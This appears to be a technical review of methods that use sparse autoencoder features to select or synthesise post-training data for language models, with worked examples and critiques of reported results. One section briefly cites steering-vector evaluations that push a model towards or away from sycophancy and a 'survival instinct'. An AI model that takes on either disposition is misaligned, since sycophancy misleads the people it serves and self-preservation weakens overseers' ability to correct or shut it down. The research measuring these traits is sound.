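# Using sparse autoencoder features to select post-training data for language models

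## Post-training data and sparse autoencoders

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it is trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then uses far less data to turn this text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, works through problems and refuses some requests. Developers can usually collect more post-training data than they can use, so they have to select examples. They usually do this without examining the model's internals, using criteria such as the length of a response, a judge's rating of it, or the share of attempts in which the model solves a problem. Since 2025, several research groups have tried using the model's internal activations instead. They record the activations on each candidate example, decompose them into features with a small second network called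 a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and choose examples based on which features are active.

### Three kinds of training data

The Allen Institute for AI applied three kinds of post-training in sequence to Olmo 3, its open family of language models. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes each in detail.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) an example is a prompt $x$ with a response $y$, and training makes the model more likely to produce that response. The loss adds up, over the response's tokens, how improbable the model found each one:

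$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns. The model imitates whatever the responses contain, including bad habits. The developers assembled 2,268,468 examples for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Stronger models wrote many of the responses, and for programming problems the developers kept only responses that passed test cases. A follow-up, *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), lists 2.9 million examples.

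A preference pair has one prompt and two responses, one of them marked as the better. The Olmo developers trained on 200,000 such pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which in its standard form minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

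where $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. The loss falls as the model favours the chosen response over the rejected one more strongly than the frozen copy did. So the lesson of a pair sits in the difference between its halves, and neither half need be good training data by itself. Olmo 3 is a neat demonstration. More SFT on responses from Qwen3 32B, a stronger model, made the Olmo model worse. The developers then used responses from that same model as the chosen halves and responses from a tiny model, Qwen3 0.6B, as the rejected ones, and preference training brought gains. They were not uniform: for the 32-billion-parameter model the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 66.2 to 70.7, while IFEval, a test of checkable instructions,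 slipped from 83.9 to 80.6.

Reinforcement learning data doesn't need to include model responses. The developers supply problems and a verifier, a program that marks answers, and the model samples its own attempts, called rollouts. Olmo's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained this way on a set of 104,869 prompts. The mathematics verifier compares the final answer with a reference using symbolic algebra, the code verifier runs tests, and the instruction verifier checks each constraint in the prompt. Programs like these can't mark open-ended chat, so a language model judges those responses and gives each a score between 0 and 1.

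### What GRPO learns from a group of rollouts

Much of this reinforcement learning runs on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an extra network to estimate how well the model ought to do on a prompt. GRPO dispenses with that network, as *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) explains, and compares rollouts for the same prompt with one another. The model samples a group of $G$ rollouts, the verifier gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each rollout gets an advantage:

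$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training then makes the tokens of rollouts with positive advantages more probable and those of rollouts with negative advantages less so.

If two of eight rollouts are correct (reward 1) and six are wrong (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The advantages in a group always sum to zero. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that when rewards are simply right or wrong, each correct rollout has an advantage of $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$, where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of correct and wrong rollouts. A single success among eight therefore gets 2.65. The positive advantages in a group sum to $\sqrt{n^+ n^-}$, which for eight rollouts is 2.65 with one success, 3.46 with two and a maximum of 4 with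 four. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) derives the same peak from the variance of the reward, $p(1-p)$ for a success rate $p$, using an approximation that leaves out one of the algorithm's safeguards against large updates. Problems that the model solves about half the time produce the largest updates.

If all eight rollouts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the advantage formula is undefined, because it divides zero by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the standard implementations and sets the advantages to zero, so the problem contributes nothing to the reward-driven update. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a natural curriculum, since learning concentrates on problems at the edge of the model's ability. That is true, but the compute used to generate these rollouts is wasted. A problem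 with a 5 per cent success rate yields eight failures in about two groups out of three ($0.95^8 \approx 0.66$) and a usable signal in the rest, so eight failures are weak evidence that a problem is beyond the model.

Olmo's variant discards groups with identical rewards and keeps sampling until the batch is full. It also omits division by the standard deviation, a step that inflates the advantages on very easy and very hard problems. In the example above, the advantages become +0.75 and −0.25. They are still zero when all the rewards are identical.

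### Why developers select, and by what signals

The most obvious reason to select post-training data is to save compute, especially in reinforcement learning. The Olmo developers estimate that generating rollouts took about five times as much compute as the training itself for the 32-billion-parameter model, and about fourteen times as much for the smaller one.

Adding data can also make a model worse. In one set of experiments, the Olmo team started with a base mix of 100,000 SFT examples and added up to 100,000 more from one other source at a time. Adding instruction-following data built around invented personas raised IFEval from 35.7 to 70.4 but lowered a coding score from 35.4 to 25.0. Developers can't run a trial like that for each of two million examples, so they use signals that take little compute to calculate for each example.

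Quality scores come from people or, more often now, from a language model. AlpaGasus, an early method, had ChatGPT grade instruction data and kept only the highest-scoring examples. Picking the longest responses is cruder but hard to beat, and Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025) treat it as a serious baseline in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*. The #InsTag method labels the intention behind each instruction and adds examples that bring new labels, but in tests by Yang and colleagues it ran out of new labels before selecting 5,000 of the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca instruction dataset.

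Perplexity measures how surprising the model finds a text. It is the exponential of the average SFT loss per token:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. Perplexity depends on a model, but only on its output probabilities, so it counts here as an external signal. A sophisticated score of this sort need not beat a simple one. When the Olmo developers filtered long documents for a stage before post-training, they tried a perplexity measure designed to detect long-range dependence, and it did no better than discarding the 20 per cent of texts that the gzip program compressed most and the 20 per cent that it compressed least.

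In reinforcement learning, the natural signals are the reward and the pass rate, which is the share of rollouts that the verifier accepts. Before training their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the Olmo developers sampled eight rollouts per prompt and removed every prompt with six or more successes (a pass rate above 62.5 per cent). A pass rate depends on both the problem and the model checkpoint, so it goes out of date as the model improves.

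All of these except the tags reduce an example to one number. *IRDS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for selecting reinforcement learning problems, argues that a ranking by one number cannot show when two top-ranked problems test the same weakness in the model. For example, two geometry problems may have the same pass rates as a pair with one geometry and one algebra problem. A selector needs some description of content to tell these pairs apart, and the model's activations are one possible source.

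### Why single neurons are hard to read

While a model processes text, each layer holds a vector of typically a few thousand numbers for every token. The simplest way to interpret that vector, reading it one neuron at a time, mostly fails because a single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts, a property researchers call polysemanticity.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions. In a layer with two neurons and three features, for example, the three feature directions can spread out evenly, 120 degrees apart, but there are only two axes, so at least one neuron must take part in more than one feature. Thousands of dimensions leave room for a great many directions that are nearly at right angles, and the overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once. Barez,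 Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can arise even where there are no more features than neurons. Still, directions in activation space are often easier to interpret than neurons, and a data selection method that finds useful directions does not need the full hypothesis to hold.

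### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE learns such directions from examples, with no list of concepts to look for. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from that sparse code. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic version, for an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers and a dictionary of $n$ features, as

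$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ computes a score for one feature, and the ReLU function replaces negative scores with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction; the decoder multiplies every direction by its feature's strength and adds up the results. The vectors $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets. Training minimises

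$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

Minimizing the squared reconstruction error makes the reconstruction more accurate. The penalty $\|z\|_1$, the sum of the feature strengths, encourages sparsity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the error. Penalizing the number of active features would be more direct, but that number has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot use it. The network could reduce the sum without becoming sparser by making every strength small and every decoder direction long, so researchers usually fix the directions at length one. Even then, the penalty lowers the strength of features that are clearly present.

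The TopK version avoids the penalty altogether. It keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the others to zero:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$$

BatchTopK, which Li and colleagues use, averages the limit of $k$ active features per token over a batch, so one token may have more than $k$ active features and another fewer. JumpReLU leaves scores above a threshold $\theta$ unchanged and sets lower ones to zero. In the original design, the SAE learns a threshold for each feature. Yang and colleagues, who applied SAE features to instruction data selection in 2025, train a TopK SAE and then use one fixed threshold when reading its features.

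As a toy example of the arithmetic, suppose each activation has three numbers and the dictionary has five features with invented labels. The encoder's rows equal the decoder's directions, and all offsets are zero. The token "triangle" in a mathematics question has the activation $x = (3.5,\ 3.5,\ 6.0)$.

| Feature | Direction | Score | TopK, k = 2 | JumpReLU, θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | (1, 0, 0) | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
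| French text | (0, 1, 0) | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Geometry | (0, 0, 1) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Question | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Python code | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |

The score for "question" is $0.6 \times 3.5 + 0.8 \times 3.5 = 4.9$. With TopK, the active features are "geometry" and "question", and the decoder returns $6.0 \times (0, 0, 1) + 4.9 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.94,\ 3.92,\ 6.00)$, a squared error of 0.49. All five scores are positive, so a plain ReLU with these untrained weights would leave all five features active and overshoot to $(6.44,\ 5.80,\ 8.16)$, a squared error of 18.6. With ReLU, training has to lower the weak scores by adjusting the weights and offsets. A JumpReLU threshold of 3 leaves four features active, two of them spurious, while a threshold of 4 gives the same result as TopK.

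Real dictionaries are far larger. The SAE that Yang and colleagues trained has 131,072 features and keeps 128 per token, less than 0.1 per cent. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. At such sizes, many features may stop activating. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, up to 90 per cent did so without countermeasures. Initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term to reactivate dead features cut the figure to 7 per cent in the largest SAE. The reconstructions still lose a good deal of information. When Gao and colleagues substituted them for GPT-4's activations at one layer, its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. A selector that uses only SAE features has no access to the information missing from the reconstruction.

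### From tokens to training examples

An SAE produces one code per token, but a selector needs one description per example. Pooling combines the token codes into that description, and it changes the outcome even though it seems routine.

Suppose the toy example has four tokens. "Geometry" has strengths 6.0, 0, 0 and 2.0 on them, "question" has 4.9, 5.1, 4.6 and 5.4, and "digits" has 0, 9.0, 0 and 0. Averaging over tokens gives 2.0, 5.0 and 2.25, so "question" is the strongest feature. Taking the maximum gives 6.0, 5.4 and 9.0, which makes "digits" the strongest. A selector that only records which features exceed a threshold of 3 on at least one token records all three and ignores the differences in their strengths.

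A mean dilutes brief activations in long responses, so the single 9.0 would shrink to about 0.02 in a response of 400 tokens. Maxima and sets of active features tend to grow with length, because a longer text has more chances to activate a feature. On Alpaca, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the length of a text and the number of features it activates.

Every method chooses, explicitly or by default, how to pool feature activations, which model to read them from, and what text to train the SAE on. Li and colleagues train a separate SAE for each model they improve. Yang and colleagues read features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and use the selected data to train other models, chiefly Llama-2-13B. This assumes that features in one model help predict what another will learn. The SAE's training text matters because an SAE can only learn features that the text activates. Yang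 and colleagues used 10 billion tokens of general web text, while Li and colleagues used a collection of mathematics problems.

Features can be taken from the tokens of the prompt, the response or both, though in a preference pair only the responses differ. Yang and colleagues exclude the beginning-of-sequence token from SAE training because they consider it useless and even harmful. They use a threshold of 10 to decide which features are present in an example, and represent the example as the set of those features. Li and colleagues instead average each feature's strength over the tokens and add up the averages within 256 groups of related features. None of these choices establishes whether the name a person gives a feature or group is accurate.

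Practice differs on which layer to use. Gao and colleagues chose one five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, reasoning that a layer near the end has many features, while the very last ones specialise in predicting the next token. Both selection methods read the final layer. Yang and colleagues compared layers 31 and 29 by training models on 1,000 examples selected with each. Across the four IFEval measures, scores ranged from 24.21 to 37.53 per cent with layer 31 and from 21.44 to 35.25 per cent with layer 29. This favours the later layer by two or three points, but both layers are close to the end of the network, so the comparison does not test the middle layers.

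## Choosing or generating examples to cover more features

Once every example has a set of active features, a selector can favour examples with features that the rest of the subset lacks. The reasoning is that a model should learn more from an example of something new than from another near-copy of a question. Yang and colleagues at Meta built two selection rules on this idea, SAE-GreedSelect and SAE-SimScale. Both ignore example quality so that the experiments test only diversity.

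### Two rules for collecting features

The feature sets come from the TopK SAE on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct described earlier. Each rule sorts the pool from the longest instruction to the shortest and works down the list, keeping a running set $T$ of all the features that the accepted examples activate. GreedSelect accepts a candidate with feature set $T_q$ if

$$|T \cup T_q| > |T|$$

which means that the candidate adds at least one new feature. SimScale accepts it if

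$$\frac{|T \cap T_q|}{|T|} < 0.8$$

so it rejects a candidate only if the candidate repeats at least 80 per cent of the running set. After each acceptance, the candidate's features join $T$. If a rule reaches the end of the list before the subset is full, it empties $T$ and goes through the leftover examples again. This restart is how GreedSelect avoids the fate of #InsTag, which ran out of new tags.

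Suppose the pool has four examples and the budget is three. The feature labels are again invented.

| Example | Instruction | Active features | GreedSelect | SimScale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 words | geometry, digits, question, proof, table | accept | accept |
| B | 45 words | geometry, digits, question, proof, Python | accept (adds Python) | reject (4/5 = 0.8) |
| C | 30 words | geometry, question | reject (adds nothing) | accept (2/5 = 0.4) |
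| D | 12 words | question, French | accept (adds French) | accept (1/5 = 0.2) |

GreedSelect chooses A, B and D, which cover all seven features. SimScale chooses A, C and D, which cover six, because it rejects B, which has a new feature, and accepts C, which doesn't. With a budget of four, GreedSelect would start a second pass with an empty set and take C.

SimScale divides the overlap by the size of the running set $T$, which keeps growing. Once $T$ is more than 1.25 times as large as a candidate's own set, the ratio can't reach 0.8. In a pool of 52,000 varied examples, this should happen after accepting a few examples. From then on, the printed rule accepts every candidate in order of length, so it should select almost the same subset as a baseline that takes the longest instructions. But the two get clearly different scores in the experiments, so either the code that Yang and colleagues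 ran differs from the printed rule, or small changes to a subset can move the scores by several points.

GreedSelect is probably biased towards long instructions too. It accepts any candidate that adds at least one feature, and almost any long example near the top of the list will do so.

### Results on instruction following

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on subsets of two instruction datasets, Alpaca and WizardLM (70,000 examples). They compared their selection rules with #InsTag, selecting the examples with the longest instructions, selecting those with the longest responses, and an embedding filter that skips any example whose dense embedding is too similar to that of an example already chosen. The table gives the strictest of the four IFEval measures, the percentage of prompts for which the response follows every checkable instruction.

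| Method | Alpaca 1,000 | Alpaca 3,000 | Alpaca 5,000 | WizardLM 1,000 | WizardLM 3,000 | WizardLM 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #InsTag | 20.70 | 22.37 | – | 25.51 | 30.87 | 32.72 |
| Longest instructions | 18.30 | 30.31 | 27.36 | 23.48 | 28.28 | 31.61 |
| Longest responses | 19.41 | 21.81 | 21.99 | 22.37 | 24.95 | 27.54 |
| Embedding filter | 21.63 | 23.11 | 27.17 | 24.95 | 28.47 | 30.50 |
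| GreedSelect | 26.80 | 29.76 | 26.99 | 24.77 | 34.75 | 31.98 |
| SimScale | 23.48 | 28.84 | 29.02 | 25.80 | 29.76 | 33.46 |

Training on all the data gave a score of 36.23 for Alpaca and 35.49 for WizardLM. No subset matched the full dataset on this measure, but GreedSelect with 3,000 WizardLM examples scored within one point of it.

One of the two SAE rules comes first in five of the six columns, but it's hard to predict which one. GreedSelect leads the embedding filter by five points with 1,000 Alpaca examples and falls slightly behind it with 5,000. With 3,000, choosing the longest instructions beats both SAE rules by only half a point, and GreedSelect is ahead on the three more lenient measures.

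Yang and colleagues don't report how much scores vary across repeated training runs, but their paper gives some idea. In their comparisons of different SAEs and layers, GreedSelect with the same SAE and 1,000 Alpaca examples scores 24.21 instead of 26.80. This 2.6-point difference is larger than three of the five leads in the table. In the text, they also credit SimScale with the best lenient score for 3,000 WizardLM examples, 50.96, but their results list that score for GreedSelect and 44.24 for SimScale.

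The columns don't isolate the effect of subset size either, because the models trained for 15 epochs (passes through the data) on 1,000 or 3,000 examples but for only 5 epochs on 5,000. Counting repeats, a model processed 45,000 examples in the 3,000-example runs and 25,000 in the 5,000-example runs. This may be why several methods get worse with more data.

A second test, AlpacaEval 2.0, uses a judge model to compare responses with those of a reference model. The model trained on 5,000 WizardLM examples chosen by GreedSelect won 22.81 per cent of comparisons after a correction for length, against 9.55 per cent for the embedding filter and 6.08 per cent for #InsTag. On IFEval, however, the #InsTag subset of the same size did slightly better than GreedSelect's. The two tests measure different things, so a subset could do well on only one of them, but a single unreplicated result so different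 from the others is weak evidence for a general claim.

Results on other models were mixed. On Gemma-2-9B, SimScale had the best strict score at every subset size, but GreedSelect scored below both length baselines at 5,000 examples. On Llama-2-7B with 1,000 examples, selecting the longest responses gave a higher strict score than either SimScale or GreedSelect. Scores on knowledge benchmarks changed little whichever subset the models trained on.

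The SAE is applied to a different model from the ones being trained, so its features contain no information about what Llama-2 or Gemma has already learned. Yang and colleagues also repeated GreedSelect on Alpaca with a public SAE trained on Gemma-2-9B in place of the original. With the public SAE, the strict score was 23.66 for 1,000 examples and 31.61 for 3,000, compared with 24.21 and 29.76 for the original. This suggests that the rule needs a reasonable description of content, but that it matters little which model the description comes from.

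The most serious omission is that none of the comparisons includes a random subset of the same size. Without one, a reader can tell that the SAE rules usually beat certain other rules, but not how much any of the rules improves on random selection.

### Nested concepts with diminishing returns

In each pass, GreedSelect counts a feature as covered once one example activates it, however weak the example is. *H-MSAE* (Cui, Cui and colleagues, 2026) replaces this rule with a score that increases with each further example of a concept, by a smaller amount each time, and gives more weight to good examples.

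Their encoder is Qwen3-8B with its weights frozen. It turns each complete conversation into one vector of 4,096 numbers, so a feature here describes a whole conversation and the token-pooling problem moves into the embedding. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested dolls, then decomposes the vector. It has 16,384 features in a fixed order, and training asks it to rebuild the vector three times, from the first 1,024 features, from the first 4,096 and from all of them:

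$$\text{loss} = \alpha_1 E_{1024} + \alpha_2 E_{4096} + \alpha_3 E_{16384}$$

where $E_m$ is the average squared error when the SAE rebuilds the vector from the first $m$ features, and the constants $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ weight the three errors. The first 1,024 have to do the job alone, which pushes them towards broad concepts, and the later ones can fill in detail.

Next, Cui and colleagues link each fine concept to the four coarser concepts with the highest containment. Containment is the share of conversations with the fine concept that also have the coarser one. If "circle theorems" is active in 100 conversations and "geometry" is active in 90 of those, the containment is 0.9. Each fine concept passes part of its activation up to those four, so an example about circle theorems also counts towards geometry.

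To score a subset $S$, the method first totals the coverage $c_f$ of each concept $f$, and then adds up the concepts with diminishing returns:

$$c_f = \sum_{x \in S} w(x)\, a_f(x), \qquad F(S) = \sum_f \lambda_f \left[(c_f + \epsilon)^{0.85} - \epsilon^{0.85}\right]$$

Here $a_f(x)$ is the strength of concept $f$ in example $x$ after the passing-up step, $w(x)$ is a weight that grows with the example's quality, $\lambda_f$ is the weight of the concept's level, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The scorer model released with DEITA, an earlier selection method, grades the quality of the examples.

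The exponent determines how fast the reward fades. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, the first unit of coverage for a concept is worth 1, the second 0.80, the eleventh 0.60 and the hundred-and-first about 0.43. The reward fades much more slowly than under GreedSelect, which gives none after the first occurrence. This suits a selection of 50,000 examples, in which a common skill should appear many times.

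To fill the subset, the selector repeatedly samples up to 43 candidates and adds the one that raises $F$ the most. Checking all 930,000 eligible examples at each of 50,000 steps would take far too long. Because the quality scorer tends to give short examples higher scores, the selector also divides the pool into 40 bins by length and gives each bin a quota proportional to the average length of its examples.

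Cui and colleagues selected 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in the Tulu 3 instruction dataset and trained models from several families on them. Their main score averages six benchmarks with fixed answers and three graded by a judge model, with each group weighted equally. The strongest baseline was usually MIG, which uses a language model to tag every example and spreads the selection over a graph of the tags. Over three training runs each, H-MSAE beat MIG by 1.05 points on Qwen3-1.7B, 1.56 on Qwen3-4B, 0.62 on Qwen3-8B and 0.87 on Mistral-7B. The lead on Qwen3-8B came entirely from the judge-graded benchmarks, since MIG averaged higher on the others (80.84 against 80.65).

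The subset also did better than the full dataset on all three Qwen3 base models, but not on Llama-3.1-8B, where the full dataset scored 53.59 and H-MSAE scored 51.83.

In ablations on Qwen3-4B, the full method scored 58.86, selection by quality grades alone under the same length quotas scored 58.14, and random selection under those quotas scored 56.64. Quality grades therefore account for 1.5 of the 2.2 points gained over random selection, and coverage of SAE concepts accounts for the other 0.7. Using only the finest concepts lowered the score by 1.3 points. Using all three levels without connecting them lowered it by only 0.15, less than the variation between training runs, so the nested dictionary is useful but the hierarchy built on it adds very little.

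H-MSAE has a clearer advantage in speed. Selection took 7 hours and 22 minutes on one GPU, against 36 and a half hours for MIG, most of which went on writing tags. Almost all of H-MSAE's time went on computing the embeddings and quality grades, and only about five minutes went on training the SAE and encoding the whole pool.

Cui and colleagues also reran the two rules from Meta with 50,000 examples. GreedSelect averaged 44.03 on Qwen3-1.7B and 55.74 on Qwen3-4B, 2.3 and 3.1 points below H-MSAE. SimScale was 2.7 and 2.4 points below H-MSAE. Both rules scored less than a point above a random subset in the same study. One would expect the older rules to do poorly at this size, since GreedSelect has to restart whenever new features run out and neither rule accounts for quality.

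H-MSAE uses one set of Qwen3-8B embeddings for every model it trains, so the concepts come from a fixed encoder even for the Qwen models. Reusing one selection for many models saves compute, but the selection stays the same whether a model is weak at mathematics or already good at it.

### Regions first, then features

A selector that uses a single global score could still choose most of its examples from one part of the pool. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Data Selection via Manifold Coverage and Sparse Feature Coverage*, prevent this by dividing the pool into regions and selecting examples within each. They call the method MASS and test it on data for vision-language models, whose prompts can include images.

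MASS makes two embeddings of each example with a small separate model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B. The first covers only the prompt. A dense autoencoder, which has a narrow middle layer but no sparsity, compresses this embedding to 32 numbers, and a standard clustering algorithm groups the examples by these numbers. MASS then selects the same fraction of each group for the subset.

The second embedding covers prompt and response together, because the response is part of what the model learns. A TopK SAE with 131,072 features, at most 64 of them active, decomposes it. Within a group, the coverage gain of a candidate with $m$ active features is, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

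$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{s_j}{s_j^{\max}\,(1 + n_j)}$$

where $s_j$ is the strength of the candidate's $j$th active feature, $s_j^{\max}$ the highest strength of that feature anywhere in the pool, and $n_j$ the number of examples already chosen from the group that activate it. A candidate with two features at half their maximum strength, one of them new and the other already covered three times, gains $(0.5 + 0.5/4)/2 \approx 0.31$. The average over active features keeps an example from scoring well merely by having many of them.

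MASS adds a quality grade between 0 and 1 from a vision-language model to each candidate's feature score and takes the candidate with the highest total. A feature can contribute at most a tenth of its original value after nine chosen examples have activated it, while the grades never shrink. If a candidate has 64 active features and only one is new, that feature adds at most 1/64 to the score. As a group fills up, even small differences in the grades can therefore outweigh a new feature.

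Sun and colleagues report performance relative to training on the full dataset, which counts as 100. With 5, 10 and 15 per cent of the data, MASS reached 99.50, 102.12 and 103.23 on Vision-Flan, a general instruction dataset, and 99.65, 99.83 and 102.82 on LLaVA-CoT, a reasoning dataset. These averages over three runs beat all nine baselines, though a much older score called EL2N came close on LLaVA-CoT with 15 per cent of the data, at 102.46.

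The SAE stage contributes more to the score than the regions do. With 10 per cent of Vision-Flan, selecting by SAE features without the regions reached 101.44, and sampling at random within the regions reached 97.71. Adding the regions to the SAE stage raised the score by 0.68 points, but this gain depended on how much Sun and colleagues compressed the prompt embeddings. When they used 16 numbers instead of 32, the score dropped to 98.86, well below the version without regions, yet with 8 numbers it was 100.66. A smooth trade-off between too little and too much compression would not produce that pattern, so the success of 32 may be partly luck.

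Like H-MSAE, MASS applies an SAE to embeddings from a separate encoder. It uses no information from the models being trained, LLaVA-V1.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct. Both methods are evidence that sparse codes are useful for describing a dataset and making it more diverse, but neither tests whether a model's own activations can be used to identify what it needs to learn.

### Generating examples for missing features

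The rules so far only select from existing examples, so if none of those examples activates a feature for phishing, phishing will stay uncovered. In *Less is Enough*, presented at ICML, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the missing examples. They are a different team from the one behind IRDS.

Their measure is Feature Activation Coverage (FAC). It compares a dataset with a larger anchor set that stands for the target task. A feature counts as covered if its strength exceeds a threshold on at least one token of at least one example. Let $F_{\text{anchor}}$ be the task-related features that the anchor set covers and $F_{\text{data}}$ those that the dataset in question covers. Then

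$$\text{FAC} = \frac{|F_{\text{data}}|}{|F_{\text{anchor}}|}, \qquad F_{\text{miss}} = F_{\text{anchor}} \setminus F_{\text{data}}$$

The second set contains the missing features, which are active somewhere in the anchor set but nowhere in the dataset. The default threshold is zero, so any activation counts as active.

FAC Synthesis, the method built on this measure, starts with an SAE on layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, halfway through the network. The SAE has 65,536 features, 20 active at a time, and Li and colleagues trained it on about 711,000 user queries. To find the features relevant to the task, they give GPT-4o mini the ten text spans that activate each feature most strongly, and it summarises what the spans have in common and rates how relevant that is. For toxicity detection, a feature that responds to questions about whom to rob passes, while one that responds to the word "According"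 fails. Two human annotators checked samples of the accepted features and agreed that 84 to 86 per cent were relevant.

The generation has two steps for each missing feature:

1. A language model writes a few candidates from the feature's description. The SAE scores them, and the method keeps one that activates the feature strongly and one that barely does.
2. The model sees this pair as a demonstration and writes more candidates. The SAE scores these too, and only the highest-scoring ones that exceed the threshold enter the dataset.

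For the robbery feature, one generated example was a query asking what to steal from a rich neighbour's house. The contrasting pair helps the generator produce text that activates the intended feature. For toxicity, the two-step procedure covered 81.8 per cent of the missing features, against 69.6 per cent when the generator worked from descriptions alone. However, these figures include features that activate only faintly. With an activation threshold of 1.0, they fall to 45.8 and 41.1 per cent, so nearly half of the features that the two-step data covers are only weakly present. The same SAE is used to identify the missing features and to check whether the new examples activate them.

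Li and colleagues support the method with an error bound. For a model trained on generated data, the gap between its loss on the real task and its loss on the training data is at most

$$2C \cdot \Delta_{\text{TV}}(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{D}_{\text{gen}}) + \text{sampling error}$$

where $C$ is the largest possible loss and $\Delta_{\text{TV}}$ measures how far the distribution of generated examples lies from that of the real task. Matching the feature distributions lowers one part of this distance. The other part is the difference between texts that have identical features, and coverage does nothing about it. Their argument for the sampling error also pulls against the aim of diversity, since it favours datasets with low entropy, and a dataset of near-copies has very low entropy. The theory makes a case for not leaving features out. It does not show that filling the gaps must improve a model.

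### What the generated examples achieved

Li and colleagues tested the methods on four tasks, using benchmarks separate from the anchor data. In toxicity detection, a classifier tries to find the 7 per cent of real user queries that are toxic, and is scored by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), where higher is better. In reward modelling, a model learns to pick the better of two responses. The steering task uses the examples to compute a direction in activation space. Adding this direction during generation should make the model more or less sycophantic, or more or less concerned with its own survival. Instruction following is measured by the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. All the other methods in the table generated the same number of examples as FAC Synthesis.

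| Task | Baseline | Full human-annotated data | Best rival synthesis method | FAC Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection (AUPRC) | 38.97 | 49.59 | 58.83 | 62.60 |
| Reward modelling (accuracy) | 62.90 | 71.21 | 72.75 | 76.22 |
| Steering, sycophancy | 16.67 | 28.00 | 21.33 | 40.67 |
| Steering, survival instinct | −2.00 | 14.00 | 23.33 | 40.00 |
| Instruction following (win rate) | 1.80 | 7.21 | 11.26 | 20.27 |

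The most striking result is for instruction following, where Li and colleagues judge the win rate from 2,000 generated examples to be on a par with published results for Magpie, a synthesis method that used 300,000. The lead on toxicity is less certain, because scores for both FAC Synthesis and the closest competing method vary by about four points between runs. I would disregard the steering results. The anchor data yielded only five missing features for sycophancy and seven for survival instinct, and three generated examples passed the filter. With so few examples, some competing methods' scores varied by more than 30 points between runs.

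Across datasets made by different methods, FAC correlates with performance at 0.95 for toxicity, 0.85 for reward modelling and 0.72 for instruction following. Some other property that good datasets share could explain these correlations, but Li and colleagues also tested coverage more directly by varying it. When they targeted 30, 60 and then 100 per cent of the missing features, reward-model accuracy rose from 68.64 to 71.64 to 74.76 per cent. Covering more features normally means generating more examples, so for toxicity they also held the total at 200 examples, and performance still rose with coverage. Targeting SAE features at random produced an AUPRC of 50.61, twelve points below the full method. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that the choice of target features matters.

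The method tolerates a fair amount of labelling error. Flipping 20 per cent of the relevance labels lowered the toxicity score from 62.60 to 59.69, and attaching the wrong summaries to 20 per cent of the features lowered it to 58.85. Doubling the dictionary size had almost no effect. Weighting features by how strongly the data activates them, instead of counting them as present or absent, gave a score of 63.01. Li and colleagues think that features from a single layer may not be enough for complex reasoning.

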